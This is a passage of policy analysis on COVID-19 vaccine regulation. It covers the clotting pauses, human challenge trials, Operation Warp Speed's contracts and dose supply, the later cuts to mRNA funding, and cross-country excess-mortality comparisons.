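By then European doctors had found a dangerous side effect. A few people developed blood clots, often in veins that drain the brain, together with a low count of platelets, the cells that help blood clot. By March 16, 17 European Union countries had suspended the vaccine, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. The European regulator was examining 15 clots in deep veins and 22 in the lungs. Critics of the suspensions argued that millions of people had taken the vaccine and some would have had clots without it. Mowshowitz titled his March 18 post "An Expected Quantity of Blood Clots."

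That argument works for ordinary clots but not for this combination, which is extremely rare in unvaccinated people. Britain's regulator eventually counted about 16 cases per million first doses, and the rate was about twice as high in adults under 50 as in older people. Nearly a fifth of the patients died.

AstraZeneca's vaccine was still an excellent choice for most adults. In April 2021 Cambridge statisticians compared its benefits and harms over 16 weeks at a low level of infection. For every 100,000 people in their sixties, it would prevent 14 intensive care admissions and cause 0.2 cases of serious harm. For every 100,000 in their twenties, it would prevent 0.8 admissions and cause 1.1 cases of serious harm. Britain offered people under 30 a different vaccine that month and extended this to everyone under 40 in May. Denmark stopped using the AstraZeneca vaccine.

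Stopping the vaccine for everyone was therefore hard to defend in a country short of other vaccines, but restricting it by age was sensible. The people it harmed have a claim on the governments that promoted it. According to *Covid Inquiry calls for reform of Vaccine Damage Payment Scheme* (2026), a summary by the law firm Leigh Day, the British inquiry judged vaccination a success overall but acknowledged the deaths and serious injuries and wanted better support for the families.

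### The Johnson & Johnson pause

Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, like AstraZeneca's, uses a harmless virus to carry a coronavirus gene into cells, and turned out to cause the same clotting disorder. On April 13, 2021, the FDA and CDC recommended that clinics stop using it after six of the 6.8 million people vaccinated, all women, developed clots. Ten days later, after finding 15 cases, including three deaths, they lifted the pause and added a warning.

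Tabarrok objected that officials acted "out of an abundance of caution" without ever arguing that the vaccine's risks exceeded its benefits. Their conduct fits the pattern of blame asymmetry. The agencies wanted time to look for more cases and to warn doctors not to use heparin, the usual treatment for clots, because it could make this disorder worse. The warning was useful, but they could have given it without stopping vaccination.

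The pause probably did little direct harm. Johnson & Johnson supplied about 5 percent of American doses at the time, or perhaps 1.7 million over ten days. About 700 of the roughly 130 million adults without a dose were dying each day. If the pause delayed those vaccinations by five days on average, it led to about 45 deaths. It also prevented about five cases of the disorder, given the later rate of just over three per million doses.

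The pause's effect on trust could easily have been larger. In YouGov's polls, the share of Americans who considered the vaccine safe fell from 52 percent before the pause to 37 percent just after it. Daily COVID-19 vaccinations, counting all brands, peaked that week at about 3.4 million and then declined, and some critics blamed the pause. But the most eager people had already had their shots, so daily vaccinations would have fallen anyway.

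European data provide a better comparison, because some countries suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* (Jain and Lorgelly, 2022) compared how vaccination changed in the two groups. The number of first doses, counting all COVID-19 vaccines, was about half a percent lower in the countries that paused, a difference that could easily be chance. But vaccine was scarce in Europe that spring, so when one person lost confidence and stayed home, someone else usually took the dose. The study is good evidence against a collapse in vaccination but cannot rule out a lasting loss of trust.

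The FDA later decided that the risk justified more than a warning. By May 2022 it had confirmed 60 American cases and nine deaths, and it limited Johnson & Johnson's vaccine mainly to adults who could not or would not take another kind. Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines were plentiful by then, so restricting Johnson & Johnson's to prevent even very rare deaths had almost no downside.

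## The campaign for human challenge trials

The FDA's rules on reviewing vaccines mattered only once a company had shown that its vaccine worked, which took most of 2020. Companies usually test this with a field trial, in which researchers give thousands of people a vaccine or a placebo and wait for some of them to catch the disease in ordinary life. A human challenge trial avoids this wait by deliberately infecting volunteers. Scientists had long run such trials for influenza, malaria and cholera, and in 2020 a group with money from effective altruists campaigned to use them for COVID-19. Researchers in Britain infected volunteers with the coronavirus, but only about three months after the country began vaccinating the public.

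### Why a challenge trial needs so few people

Suppose a vaccine halves the risk of infection, and researchers want a 90 percent chance of detecting this at the usual standard of proof. Let *p* be the share of the placebo group that becomes infected, *q* the share of the vaccinated group and *m* the average of the two. The number of people needed in each group is about

(1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 1.28 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)))² / (*p* − *q*)²

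If 1 percent of unvaccinated people catch the virus during a field trial, *p* is 0.01, *q* is 0.005 and each group needs more than 6,000 people. In a challenge trial, researchers choose a dose of virus that infects a large share of the placebo group. *A cost/benefit analysis of clinical trial designs for COVID-19 vaccine candidates* (Berry, Berry and colleagues, 2020) assumed that the dose would infect 90 percent. The British researchers later infected 53 percent of their volunteers.

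| Trial | Placebo group infected | People needed | Expected infections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field trial | 1% | 12,500 | 94 |
| Challenge trial, British infection rate | 53% | 140 | 56 |
| Challenge trial, Berry and colleagues' assumption | 90% | 42 | 28 |

The challenge trial needs fewer infections as well as fewer people, because everyone in it is exposed to the virus and each person who stays healthy is useful evidence about the vaccine. More than 12,000 people in the field trial also stay healthy, but most never encountered the virus, so they provide little evidence.

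### The proposal and the volunteers

The idea reached a wide audience at the end of March 2020. In *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith (2020) suggested replacing the large field trial with a challenge trial of about 100 people. The volunteers would be healthy, between 20 and 45, and living where the virus was spreading fast. Researchers would first infect a few unvaccinated people to find a suitable dose. They would then give other volunteers the vaccine or a placebo, allow time for an immune response, expose them to the virus and keep them in isolation. They would do this in small groups so they could stop early if the vaccine made the disease worse, as some vaccines against related viruses had done in animals.

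If the vaccine worked, at least 3,000 more people, including elderly people, would receive it in an ordinary study of short-term safety. Eyal and his co-authors thought this route could be several months faster than a field trial.

They argued that the trials would be ethical because the volunteers would consent and the added risk would be small. Society already lets volunteer firefighters enter burning buildings and lets people donate organs to relatives. A volunteer in a badly hit city might well catch the virus anyway, and would be guaranteed a hospital bed in the trial. Early data from China suggested that 0.03 percent of infected young people died. At that rate, the chance of a death among 100 infected volunteers would be about 3 percent. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022), a history of the debate, reports that the estimate soon fell.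 British researchers eventually put the risk of death for a healthy 30-year-old at 1 in 250,000, or a 1 in 2,500 chance of a death in a group of 100.

Josh Morrison, who had founded a group that promotes kidney donation, and Sophie Rose, a biology graduate, started 1Day Sooner in March 2020 after reading about human challenge trials. More than 32,000 people had registered interest in volunteering on its website by late July, and more than 38,000 by October. Some bioethicists worried that the trials would exploit people who needed the money. The psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues later found that people who had registered were more likely than a comparison group to do things like give blood or donate to charity. That suggests most of them meant to help, though people who sign up on a website may differ from those who would enter a paid trial.

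The group's money came partly from effective altruists. Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, announced $500,000 in May (Karnofsky 2020, *1Day Sooner*) and added $600,000 in November. In between, 1Day Sooner organized an open letter, signed by fifteen Nobel laureates, urging the US government's medical research agency, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), to start preparing for challenge trials.

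### The British trials

By May 2020 Kate Bingham, the venture capitalist who chaired Britain's Vaccine Taskforce, had asked the respiratory researcher Garth Rapeport to look into challenge trials. Scientists at Imperial College London and hVIVO, a company that runs such trials, worked through the summer without knowing whether the government would pay. In October it committed £33.6 million. The first volunteers entered the study on March 6, 2021, according to *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*.

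Killingley, Mann and colleagues (2022), in *Safety, tolerability and viral kinetics during SARS-CoV-2 human challenge in young adults*, sought a dose of virus that would safely infect at least half of the people who received it. The study did not test a vaccine, but researchers must know this dose before they can run a trial that does. They chose 36 people aged 18 to 29 from nearly 27,000 who had registered interest. None had been vaccinated or knew of any earlier infection. The researchers put drops containing a small amount of virus into their noses, starting with three people and then seven more. Any of these ten who became infected was to get the antiviral drug remdesivir as a precaution, but the researchers stopped using the drug this way after reviewing the results.

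Two of the 36 volunteers already had antibodies. Of the other 34, 18 became infected. Their virus levels peaked after about five days, and they carried live virus in their noses for about ten. Sixteen had mild to moderate symptoms and nobody became seriously ill, but 15 lost some or all of their sense of smell or found it distorted. Five still had some trouble with smell after six months. The researchers estimated that rapid tests twice a week would detect an infection before the person had produced 70 to 80 percent of their live virus.

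A second study, in Oxford, tried to infect people who had already had COVID-19. Jackson, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Safety, tolerability, viral kinetics, and immune correlates of protection*, looked for a dose that would infect half of them. They wanted this dose because almost everyone in Britain had some immunity by then, so future vaccine trials would have to use such people. They gave 36 volunteers increasing doses, up to 10,000 times the dose in the first study. Five had brief traces of the virus, but nobody developed a lasting infection. After going home, 14 of the 36 caught the omicron variant. The study showed that immunity worked well against the original virus, so researchers would need a newer strain to test vaccines.

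### Objections to deliberate infection

Critics of the trials worried most that doctors could not rescue a volunteer who became very ill. Levine, Abdullah and colleagues (2020), in *Viewpoint of a WHO Advisory Group*, noted that no treatment could stop a mild case from becoming severe. Supporters could reply that scientists run challenge trials with common-cold viruses and RSV, another respiratory virus, though neither has a specific treatment. The review *Vaccines for COVID-19* makes this comparison but adds that those infections clear up on their own. It was reasonable to expect the same of COVID-19 in healthy people in their twenties, and the British volunteers did recover without emergency treatment.

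Long-term harm was harder to rule out. *Back to WHAT*, an article on research ethics, argues that even COVID-19 researchers knew too little about the virus to justify enrolling them. Eyal and his co-authors had answered that adults may accept serious risks they understand, and that people were already volunteering for Moderna's first vaccine trial, which had skipped the usual animal tests. Later results gave the critics some support. The infected British volunteers did slightly worse than the uninfected ones on tests of memory and planning for up to a year, although none reported lasting trouble with thinking. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Chiu and Hampshire (2025), in *Response to comment about article ‘changes in memory and cognition’*, defended the study's ethics by saying that it had used the WHO's ethical guidance and consulted the public.

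A challenge trial in young volunteers could not directly show whether a vaccine protected old people, who were the most likely to die of COVID-19. Levine and colleagues pointed out that a vaccine that protects the young may not protect the old. Eyal and his co-authors proposed comparing older people's immune responses with those of the young volunteers, but this requires knowing which immune response protects people, and nobody knew that in 2020. A challenge trial might have helped to find out, but a field trial could include older people and measure their protection directly.

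Officials also feared that if a volunteer died, the public might lose trust in vaccines generally. Berry and colleagues accepted part of this, warning that trials without proper consent and fair selection of volunteers could cause a backlash that harmed other medical research. Some scientists argued that even one death or severe illness in a healthy volunteer would be unconscionable. Berry and colleagues replied that it could be equally wrong to let tens of thousands of people die by forbidding an informed volunteer to take a calculated risk. That reply depends on the trial saving those people. Evans (2020), in *Human Infection Challenge Studies*, argued that a trial's social value depends on a real expectation that a vaccine will reach people sooner, not just the possibility.

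### How much sooner a vaccine could have come

Before infecting anyone, researchers have to choose a strain of the virus, grow it to medical standards in a high-security laboratory and find the right dose. Rosenheck reports that early estimates of how long this would take ranged from a few months to more than a year.

Berry and colleagues simulated vaccine trials starting on August 1, 2020, comparing a challenge trial with a 30,000-person field trial in which researchers check the results every month and stop once the answer is clear. In one scenario, the vaccine was 50 percent effective and people became more careful as deaths rose. If the challenge trial took 30 days to prepare, it led to approval a month earlier than the field trial and prevented about 8,000 more American deaths. If it took 90 days, approval came a month later than with the field trial, and about 8,000 more people died.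 With a year or more of preparation, the field trial was almost always faster.

Judging by the actual dates, a challenge trial could have produced a result at most nine weeks before Pfizer's field trial did. Pfizer settled on its vaccine in late July 2020. If researchers had vaccinated volunteers immediately, given them a second dose three weeks later and allowed another week for protection to develop, they could have infected the volunteers in late August and had an answer two weeks later, around September 7. Pfizer announced the first result of its field trial on November 9. Gaining the full nine weeks would have required the virus and its dose to be ready by late August, and each week of delay after that would have reduced the gain by a week.

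Britain was far from ready in time. If its government had provided the £33.6 million in May instead of October, and every later step had also come five months sooner, the first volunteers would have entered the trial in October 2020. Researchers would then only have been starting to look for the right dose of virus.

The FDA's two-month safety rule would have erased most of the time saved by an earlier result, because Pfizer's trial did not meet the rule until mid-November. An earlier result would have helped only if the FDA or another regulator had accepted a shorter wait. Eyal and his co-authors proposed relying on short-term safety data, so their plan required a change in safety policy as well as a faster test of whether the vaccine worked.

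Field trials also went quickly because so many people were catching the virus. A trial of 30,000 people reaches the 94 infections in the table once about 0.4 percent of its placebo group is infected. In September 2020, when about 40,000 Americans a day were testing positive, this would have taken about five weeks for people at average risk. At the mid-November rate of about 150,000 a day, it would have taken nine days.

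For Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines, then, the realistic gain from challenge trials was probably zero. The trials made more sense as insurance. If lockdowns had nearly eliminated the virus, field trials could have dragged on for many months, and if the first vaccines had failed, researchers could have used challenge trials to pick the best of the others. The insurance was also cheap. If the British programme had a 1 in 20 chance of saving 1,000 lives, it would have cost about £670,000 per expected life saved, well below the roughly £2 million that British officials use as the value of preventing a death. But the trials could have helped in 2020 only if the challenge virus had been ready that year.

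### What the campaign changed

*Leishmaniac Quest for Developing a Novel Vaccine Platform*, a review of vaccine research, attributes the British trials to an open letter that 1Day Sooner organized on October 14, 2020. This is very unlikely, because Bingham had started the work by May and the government announced its funding six days after the letter. Rosenheck's history gives most of the credit to Bingham, who was used to making quick decisions with incomplete data, and to scientists who already knew how to run such trials.

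The campaign may have had more influence in the United States, but it did not get a trial there. In the summer of 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH's infectious-disease institute, had a colleague, Matthew Memoli, draft a plan for a trial and hired a Colorado laboratory to make the virus. But Memoli had suggested the idea himself in early March, so the plan may not have come from the campaign. Fauci called challenge trials "Plan C or D" and said he would use them only if too little virus was circulating for field trials. The laboratory's strain was not ready until after the first vaccines were in use.

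Johnson & Johnson also paid for a strain, for commercial reasons. Its vaccine was months behind Pfizer's, and it feared that infections would become too rare to test the vaccine in a field trial. The company lost interest when that trial enrolled 45,000 people without major delays.

The NIH's reluctance fits the theory of blame asymmetry, since everyone would have known who was responsible if a volunteer died. But its officials also gave a testable reason, that field trials would be at least as fast, and they were right. They were partly lucky, because the country's failure to control the virus helped the field trials finish quickly. The NIH's choice is therefore poor evidence that officials ignore good advice. The British case suggests that outsiders have a better chance when someone with a budget already wants what they propose, but then it is hard to tell how much the outsiders contributed.

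1Day Sooner has since turned to other diseases, including hepatitis C and tuberculosis. Open Philanthropy gave it $2 million in 2021, partly to promote advance market commitments, in which governments or donors promise to buy a vaccine before anyone has developed it. The group also set up an African branch to campaign for an insurance fund that would help poor countries get vaccines in a pandemic. According to EA Forum's *1Day Sooner*, the group planned to return $350,000 meant for this campaign after the fraud at FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose charitable fund had made the grant.

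Open Philanthropy's *1Day Sooner* (2023) records another $1 million for the group, and its *1day sooner general support* (2025) records a further $3 million over two years, which gave the group funding through 2026. 1Day Sooner now also works on regulation and on preparing for future pandemics. According to *Human challenge models for vaccine development*, a 2025 meeting report, Britain's COVID-19 study was still the only challenge trial set up and run during a pandemic. The study's scientists hope to use the same methods to test vaccines that stop people from passing on the virus. A trial in another pandemic would require a new strain and a new search for the right dose, but Britain would already have the staff, the quarantine rooms and an approved way of running the trial.

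## Operation Warp Speed

In February 2020 the federal government could not supply enough working tests, yet by December it was shipping two highly effective vaccines. Much of the credit usually goes to Operation Warp Speed, a program announced on May 15, 2020 by the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Defense. According to BioCentury, skeptics said at the time that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years. The program is the strongest counterexample to a gloomy view of American government because it addressed the same disease in the same year as the testing failure.

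### How the program saved time

Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at the drug company GlaxoSmithKline, was the program's scientific leader and ran it with Gustave Perna, a four-star general. Before taking the job, Slaoui asked senior officials whether anyone would interfere and whether he would have full authority, according to an interview on 1619 Education. The Defense Department signed most of the large contracts on behalf of HHS.

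Slaoui and his colleague Matthew Hepburn explained their strategy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in a passage that Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* quotes. They wanted to back eight vaccines, two on each of four technologies, to improve the odds of having 300 million doses in the first half of 2021. They ultimately announced six, on three technologies. Pfizer and Moderna used messenger RNA (mRNA), which carries instructions for making proteins, to get the body's cells to make the coronavirus's spike protein. The immune system then learns to attack that protein. Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus to get cells to make it. Novavax and Sanofi injected the protein itself, which was the only one of the three methods with a record in licensed vaccines.

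A company normally finishes one stage of testing before it pays for the next, because each stage costs more and the vaccine may fail. One company told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that it would usually spend six months reviewing its mid-stage results before starting the final trial, but this time took three weeks (GAO, *Operation Warp Speed*, 2021). All five companies that had begun final trials by January 2021 started them before finishing their first trials. Some also ran animal studies alongside human trials, or relied on older studies of vaccines that used the same technology. They all still collected safety and antibody data from a small group of people before giving the vaccine to thousands.

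Factories also began making doses during the trials. Army engineers oversaw construction at the plants, and the State Department sped up visas for foreign technicians. Officials gave priority to 18 supply contracts under the Defense Production Act, which lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'.

### What the government bought

GAO's *COVID-19* (2021) describes very different arrangements for Pfizer and Moderna. In July 2020 the U.S. government agreed to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer at $19.50 each, but it would pay only after the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered the doses. Pfizer took no U.S. government money for development, though its German partner BioNTech received up to €375 million from the German government. The contract therefore gave Pfizer a guaranteed customer but left it with the risk that the vaccine would fail.

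Moderna received $430 million in April 2020 for trials and other development. In August the government ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each, plus $3 a dose if the FDA authorized the vaccine by the end of January. It paid as the company reached agreed milestones, so Moderna had cash to expand production before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked. Government scientists had also helped develop it. The lower price probably reflects the risk taxpayers had already taken.

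The other four companies also got development money and early payments. In return, they let officials work inside their factories and see problems as they arose. Pfizer did not give officials this access, so the government knew less about its production.

| Company | Technology | First order of 100 million doses | When the government paid | Position at the end of March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
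| Pfizer | mRNA | $1.95 billion | On delivery, after authorization | In use since December |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | At milestones | In use since December |
| Johnson & Johnson | Harmless virus | $1 billion | At milestones | Authorized in February |
| AstraZeneca | Harmless virus | $1.2 billion | At milestones | No application to the FDA |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | At milestones | In its final American trial |
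| Sanofi | Protein | $1.8 billion | At milestones | Back in mid-stage trials |

The government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020 and at least $20 billion by mid-March 2021. Later accounts, such as Quillette (2022), usually put the program's cost at $18 billion.

### Paying for doses that might be useless

Suppose a government can pay $2 billion to have 100 million doses of a vaccine made during the trials, so that they are ready three months sooner than if the government waited for the results. The vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working. If it works, paying early costs nothing extra, because the government would have bought the doses anyway. If it fails, the government loses the $2 billion. The expected waste is 0.7 × $2 billion, or $1.4 billion, in exchange for a 30 percent chance of having working doses three months sooner.

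Paying early makes sense if those three months are worth more than $1.4 billion / 0.3, or about $4.7 billion. American agencies value preventing a death at roughly $10 million, so the early doses would have to save about 470 lives. COVID-19 killed that many Americans about every five hours in the winter of 2020–21.

A company would decide differently, because it earns only the profit on its doses. Selling them three months sooner would have to bring in $4.7 billion of extra profit, more than twice what the government is paying for all of them. Companies also remembered earlier outbreaks that had ended before their vaccines were ready, leaving no customers.

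Backing several vaccines makes it more likely that at least one will work. If six vaccines each have an independent 30 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent (1 − 0.7⁶). If vaccines that use the same technology always succeed or fail together, that chance falls to 66 percent for two vaccines on each of three technologies (1 − 0.7³), and to 30 percent for six vaccines on a single technology. Slaoui's spread of technologies reduced the risk of the vaccines failing together but did not remove it, since all six targeted the spike protein.

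Even the sixth vaccine can be worth buying. If each vaccine has an independent 30 percent chance of working, the sixth will be the only one that works about 5 percent of the time (0.7⁵ × 0.3). Counting the $2 billion as wasted in every other case, the purchase breaks even if three months are worth about $38 billion, or 3,800 lives, which was less than two days of deaths.

Economists who modeled the real decision reached similar conclusions. Juan Camilo Castillo, Amrita Ahuja and colleagues estimated in *Science* in 2021 that the capacity to vaccinate three billion people a year was worth $17.4 trillion to the world, or $5,800 per person. Two doses of Pfizer's vaccine cost the American government $39. Further capacity was worth less, roughly $600 to $1,000 per person, because it would only have meant earlier vaccination for people late in the queue. Tabarrok was one of the paper's authors,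 and the group had been urging governments to spend more. But even if they overestimated the value of further capacity tenfold, its true value would still have exceeded $39 per person, so by this reckoning Operation Warp Speed spent too little.

### Doses made and doses given

Official descriptions of the program's target varied. HHS promised 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, but didn't say when the rest would arrive. Slaoui and Hepburn gave the first half of 2021 as the timeframe. At the launch, Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls about ten times too high.

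By January 31, 2021, the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of what Pfizer and Moderna had agreed to provide by the end of March. By March 29 they had released 226 million, and GAO found that they were releasing about 24 million more each week. At that rate, the program would pass 300 million around April 20, months later than Slaoui's first promise but well within the published target.

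Some of the money went to waste, as one would expect. Sanofi's vaccine did poorly in early trials, AstraZeneca's never reached American patients, and the FDA did not authorize Novavax's until 2022. In March 2021 workers at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions ruined about 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine by contaminating them with ingredients of AstraZeneca's. The Defense Department had lent staff to Emergent to help with quality control.

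Administering the doses went badly at first. Officials had talked of vaccinating 20 million people by the end of December, but by December 30 the CDC had counted fewer than three million, although more than 12 million doses had been distributed. In January, the Washington Examiner's *Operation Warp Speed's success* reported that 36 million doses had been distributed and just over 16 million injected. The American Prospect (2021) warned that at the first month's pace, vaccinating enough people would take years.

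Slow reporting explains part of the gap, because some injections took four or five days to appear in the CDC's count. But state and local officials told GAO that they often did not know how many doses they would get or when, which made it hard to plan clinics. They had to hire and train staff while tracing infected people's contacts. GAO had recommended a national distribution plan in September 2020. By mid-December, the federal government had given states only about $340 million to prepare, and Congress did not approve the main $8.75 billion for distribution until the end of that month.

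Clinics also got better at administering the doses they received. By March 27, they had given 148 million of 181 million doses, or 82 percent, up from about 44 percent in January.

### Explaining the success

Admirers see the program as proof that the government can do difficult things. The writer Adler called it a triumph of industrial policy that "demonstrated American competence," and Perna (2021) told the Senate it was "the greatest public-private partnership in modern times." A few officials could order vaccines from six companies, while vaccination depended on 64 state, local and territorial health programs and thousands of clinics, and injections fell behind. That difference is a more likely reason for the program's success in supplying doses than the common explanation that officials had a single goal they could measure, since injections are as easy to count as doses. The program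 shows that the federal government can hire capable organizations and pay them quickly, which is a narrower skill than running something itself, as the CDC did when it tried to design and make its own test kit.

Moderna had never brought a product to market before, and without early federal payments it would probably have had far fewer doses ready. Officials also had to choose what to pay for before the results were in, and they could have chosen wrongly. Skeptics can reply that the companies did the work and the government mostly paid. Their best evidence is Pfizer, which won authorization a week before Moderna without federal development money. But Pfizer supplied only about half of the doses that the government distributed in the four weeks to March 27. Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, which had taken development money, supplied the rest.

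Arnold (2022) argues that such speed required the government to suspend or ignore some of its usual procedures. This is largely true of purchasing, where about $8.8 billion of the first $13 billion went through "other transaction agreements," which let officials negotiate terms for each project instead of following the standard purchasing rules. It is less true of the science, since GAO concluded that the companies had generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations. If Arnold is right, the government is usually slow partly because of rules that its leaders can lift. That supports complaints about ordinary procedure but undermines the claim that officials cannot do better.

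The program also fits poorly with the simplest version of blame asymmetry. That version predicts that cautious officials would have waited for results, because spending billions of dollars on a failed vaccine is a visible mistake that someone can be blamed for. But in 2020 the deaths from waiting were on the news every night, and the president badly wanted a vaccine before the election. As with AIDS drugs, officials moved quickly when the victims of delay were visible.

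### How Tabarrok accounted for it

In Marginal Revolution's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), Tabarrok praised the program without reservation, calling it by far the government's most successful program against COVID-19. He complained that several books on the pandemic barely mentioned Perna. He argued that people knew a lot about the failures of the CDC and FDA but also needed to know what had worked.

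Tabarrok and the economist Michael Kremer had pressed the White House for a similar program early in the pandemic. According to Econlib, he believes he played a large part in persuading the administration. He was more modest in his own 2021 post, writing that the president's Council of Economic Advisers was "way ahead of the game" because it had published a report in September 2019 on how a partnership with industry could speed up vaccines for pandemic flu. Tomas Philipson, co-author of the study of faster drug reviews after 1992, headed the council, and Tabarrok thought Peltzman's work on the cost of FDA delay had influenced another of its economists.

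So the economic case against slow drug approval had reached the White House before the pandemic began. As with the British challenge trials, it is hard to tell how much outside advice mattered.

In Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* (2022), Tabarrok points out that the program produced no scientific discoveries and was partly lucky. He thinks a repeat would need known science, a willingness to lift regulations, benefits far larger than companies could capture, and people who were already highly motivated. His best candidate is protecting the electrical grid from solar storms, though he admits that people lack the motivation to do it. Institute for Progress' *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) likewise argues that the design suited a particular situation. Robertson and Wu (2023), in *How to Replicate the Success of Operation Warp Speed*,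 advise anyone copying the program to check the state of the underlying science first.

These conditions are sensible, but they could be used to dismiss any success as a special case while treating every failure as typical. The CDC's test also relied on known science and motivated people, and it promised enormous benefits. Most obviously, it lacked a second supplier and was subject to the FDA's rule on authorization. The comparison suggests that a program's design matters at least as much as the kind of problem it addresses.

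### The retreat from mRNA

President Trump, who launched the program, returned to office in 2025, and his administration cut off most federal support for mRNA vaccines against infectious diseases. In May it canceled Moderna's contract to develop a bird-flu vaccine. Undark's *Under Trump, mRNA Skepticism Threatens a Promising Technology* (2026) values the contract at $766 million. The Cancer Letter's *HHS halts nearly $500M in mRNA-related vaccine contracts* puts it at nearly $600 million, apparently counting only the later of two awards. On August 5, HHS announced that it would wind down 22 more projects worth nearly $500 million and start no new ones, though it let a few in their final stages finish.

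The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said the data showed that these vaccines "fail to protect effectively against upper respiratory infections like COVID and flu." The vaccines were about 95 percent effective against COVID-19 in their original trials. Their protection against infection faded within months, and new variants weakened it further, but they protected people against severe illness for much longer.

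Makary, by then the FDA's commissioner, gave a different reason in February 2026. He said he believed in the technology, but that its makers had earned more than $50 billion and could pay for their own research, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s Makary Backs mRNA Vaccines* (2026). This is a fair argument for seasonal flu vaccines, which people buy every year. It is much weaker for bird flu vaccines, because a company can sell many doses only if a pandemic happens. Operation Warp Speed had used public money because companies would not take enough of that kind of risk.

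Earlier that month, Makary's FDA had refused to review Moderna's mRNA vaccine for seasonal flu, but it reversed itself within about two weeks. Makary and his vaccine chief, Vinay Prasad, were out of office by the summer. *US FDA approves first mRNA flu shot from Moderna* (The Straits Times, 2026) links their forced resignations partly to the dispute over this application. On August 5, 2026, exactly a year after the HHS announcement, the FDA approved the vaccine for people aged 50 and over. *FDA approves first mRNA-based flu vaccine* (Haulund, Dillinger and Tirrell, 2026) reports that it was about 27 percent more effective than a standard flu shot in a trial of more than 40,000 people, a result that is hard to reconcile with Kennedy's claim about flu.

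Moderna could finish the seasonal vaccine because it expected to sell it. For bird flu, it obtained $54 million from the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international fund. That was about 7 percent of the larger figure for the canceled contract. In January 2026 Moderna's chief executive said the company did not plan to invest in new late-stage vaccine trials and blamed growing opposition to vaccines among American officials.

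## Why some countries did better than others in the pandemic

The testing failure and Operation Warp Speed both happened in the United States, so neither is good evidence about governments in general. Other governments faced the same virus at about the same time, and their results varied widely. In 2020 and 2021, the United States had around forty times as many excess deaths (deaths above the normal level) per person as South Korea.

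### Measuring the death toll

A country's official count of COVID-19 deaths depends on how completely it records them. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues, 2024) compared reported deaths with estimates of the true number up to the end of 2021. Rich countries reported about 75 percent of their COVID-19 deaths, while sub-Saharan Africa reported about 9 percent. At those rates, a sub-Saharan country could have eight times as many deaths per person as a rich country and still report a lower death rate.

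Researchers avoid this problem by using excess mortality, the number of deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier years. It includes people who died because hospitals were full. It falls when lockdowns prevent flu deaths, and it can be negative. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic*, by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington, put excess deaths worldwide at 18.2 million by the end of 2021, when governments had reported 5.94 million COVID-19 deaths. The table gives IHME's annual rates, rounded, beside each country's rank in a 2019 index of readiness for epidemics.

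| Country | Rank for readiness, 2019 | Excess deaths per 100,000 people per year, 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Not ranked | Below zero |
| New Zealand | 35 | Below zero |
| South Korea | 9 | 4 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 130 |
| United States | 1 | 180 |
| Brazil | 22 | 190 |
| World | – | 120 |

At South Korea's rate, the United States would have had about 30,000 excess deaths in those two years instead of more than a million. But neither the United States nor Brazil was among the worst. Bolivia's rate was 735, and *Saving millions of lives but some resources squandered*, which uses estimates by *The Economist*, puts Russia, Mexico and India above the United States and Brazil.

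Differences in excess mortality among the best-performing countries are too small to trust. IHME's later estimates, in *Global age-sex-specific mortality, life expectancy, and population estimates in 204 countries*, still put Taiwan, New Zealand and Iceland below zero, but they added Japan to that group and removed Australia and Singapore. The gap between South Korea and the United States is too large for any plausible revision to close.

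The figures also stop before most people in Taiwan, South Korea or New Zealand had caught the virus. All three had large waves in 2022, but by then they had vaccinated most adults. Their total reported deaths per person stayed below a third of the American rate.

Age distorts comparisons too, because COVID-19 mostly killed old people. Suppose the virus kills 1,000 of every 100,000 people over 65 and 50 of every 100,000 younger people. A country with 20 percent of its people over 65 would have 240 deaths per 100,000 (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 50), and a country with 5 percent would have about 98. If the younger country has 200, it looks better than the older one, but it has had about twice as many deaths as its age structure predicts. Brazil's result is also worse than it looks, because its share of people over 65 is little more than half the American share. However, *Covid-19 related excess mortality*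 (Madden, 2026) found that adjusting for age hardly changed the ranking of a selection of countries with good death records.

Geography helped some of the best performers. *Impact of Covid-19 control strategies on health and GDP growth outcomes*, a study of 193 jurisdictions, found that age-adjusted excess mortality on islands averaged about a third of what it was elsewhere. Taiwan and New Zealand are islands, and South Korea's only land border is closed. But Britain is mostly an island too, and it did far worse than all three.

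### Whether preparation helped

The readiness ranks in the table come from the Global Health Security Index, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security published in October 2019 with some funding from Open Philanthropy. The index scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on wider conditions such as health care and political stability.

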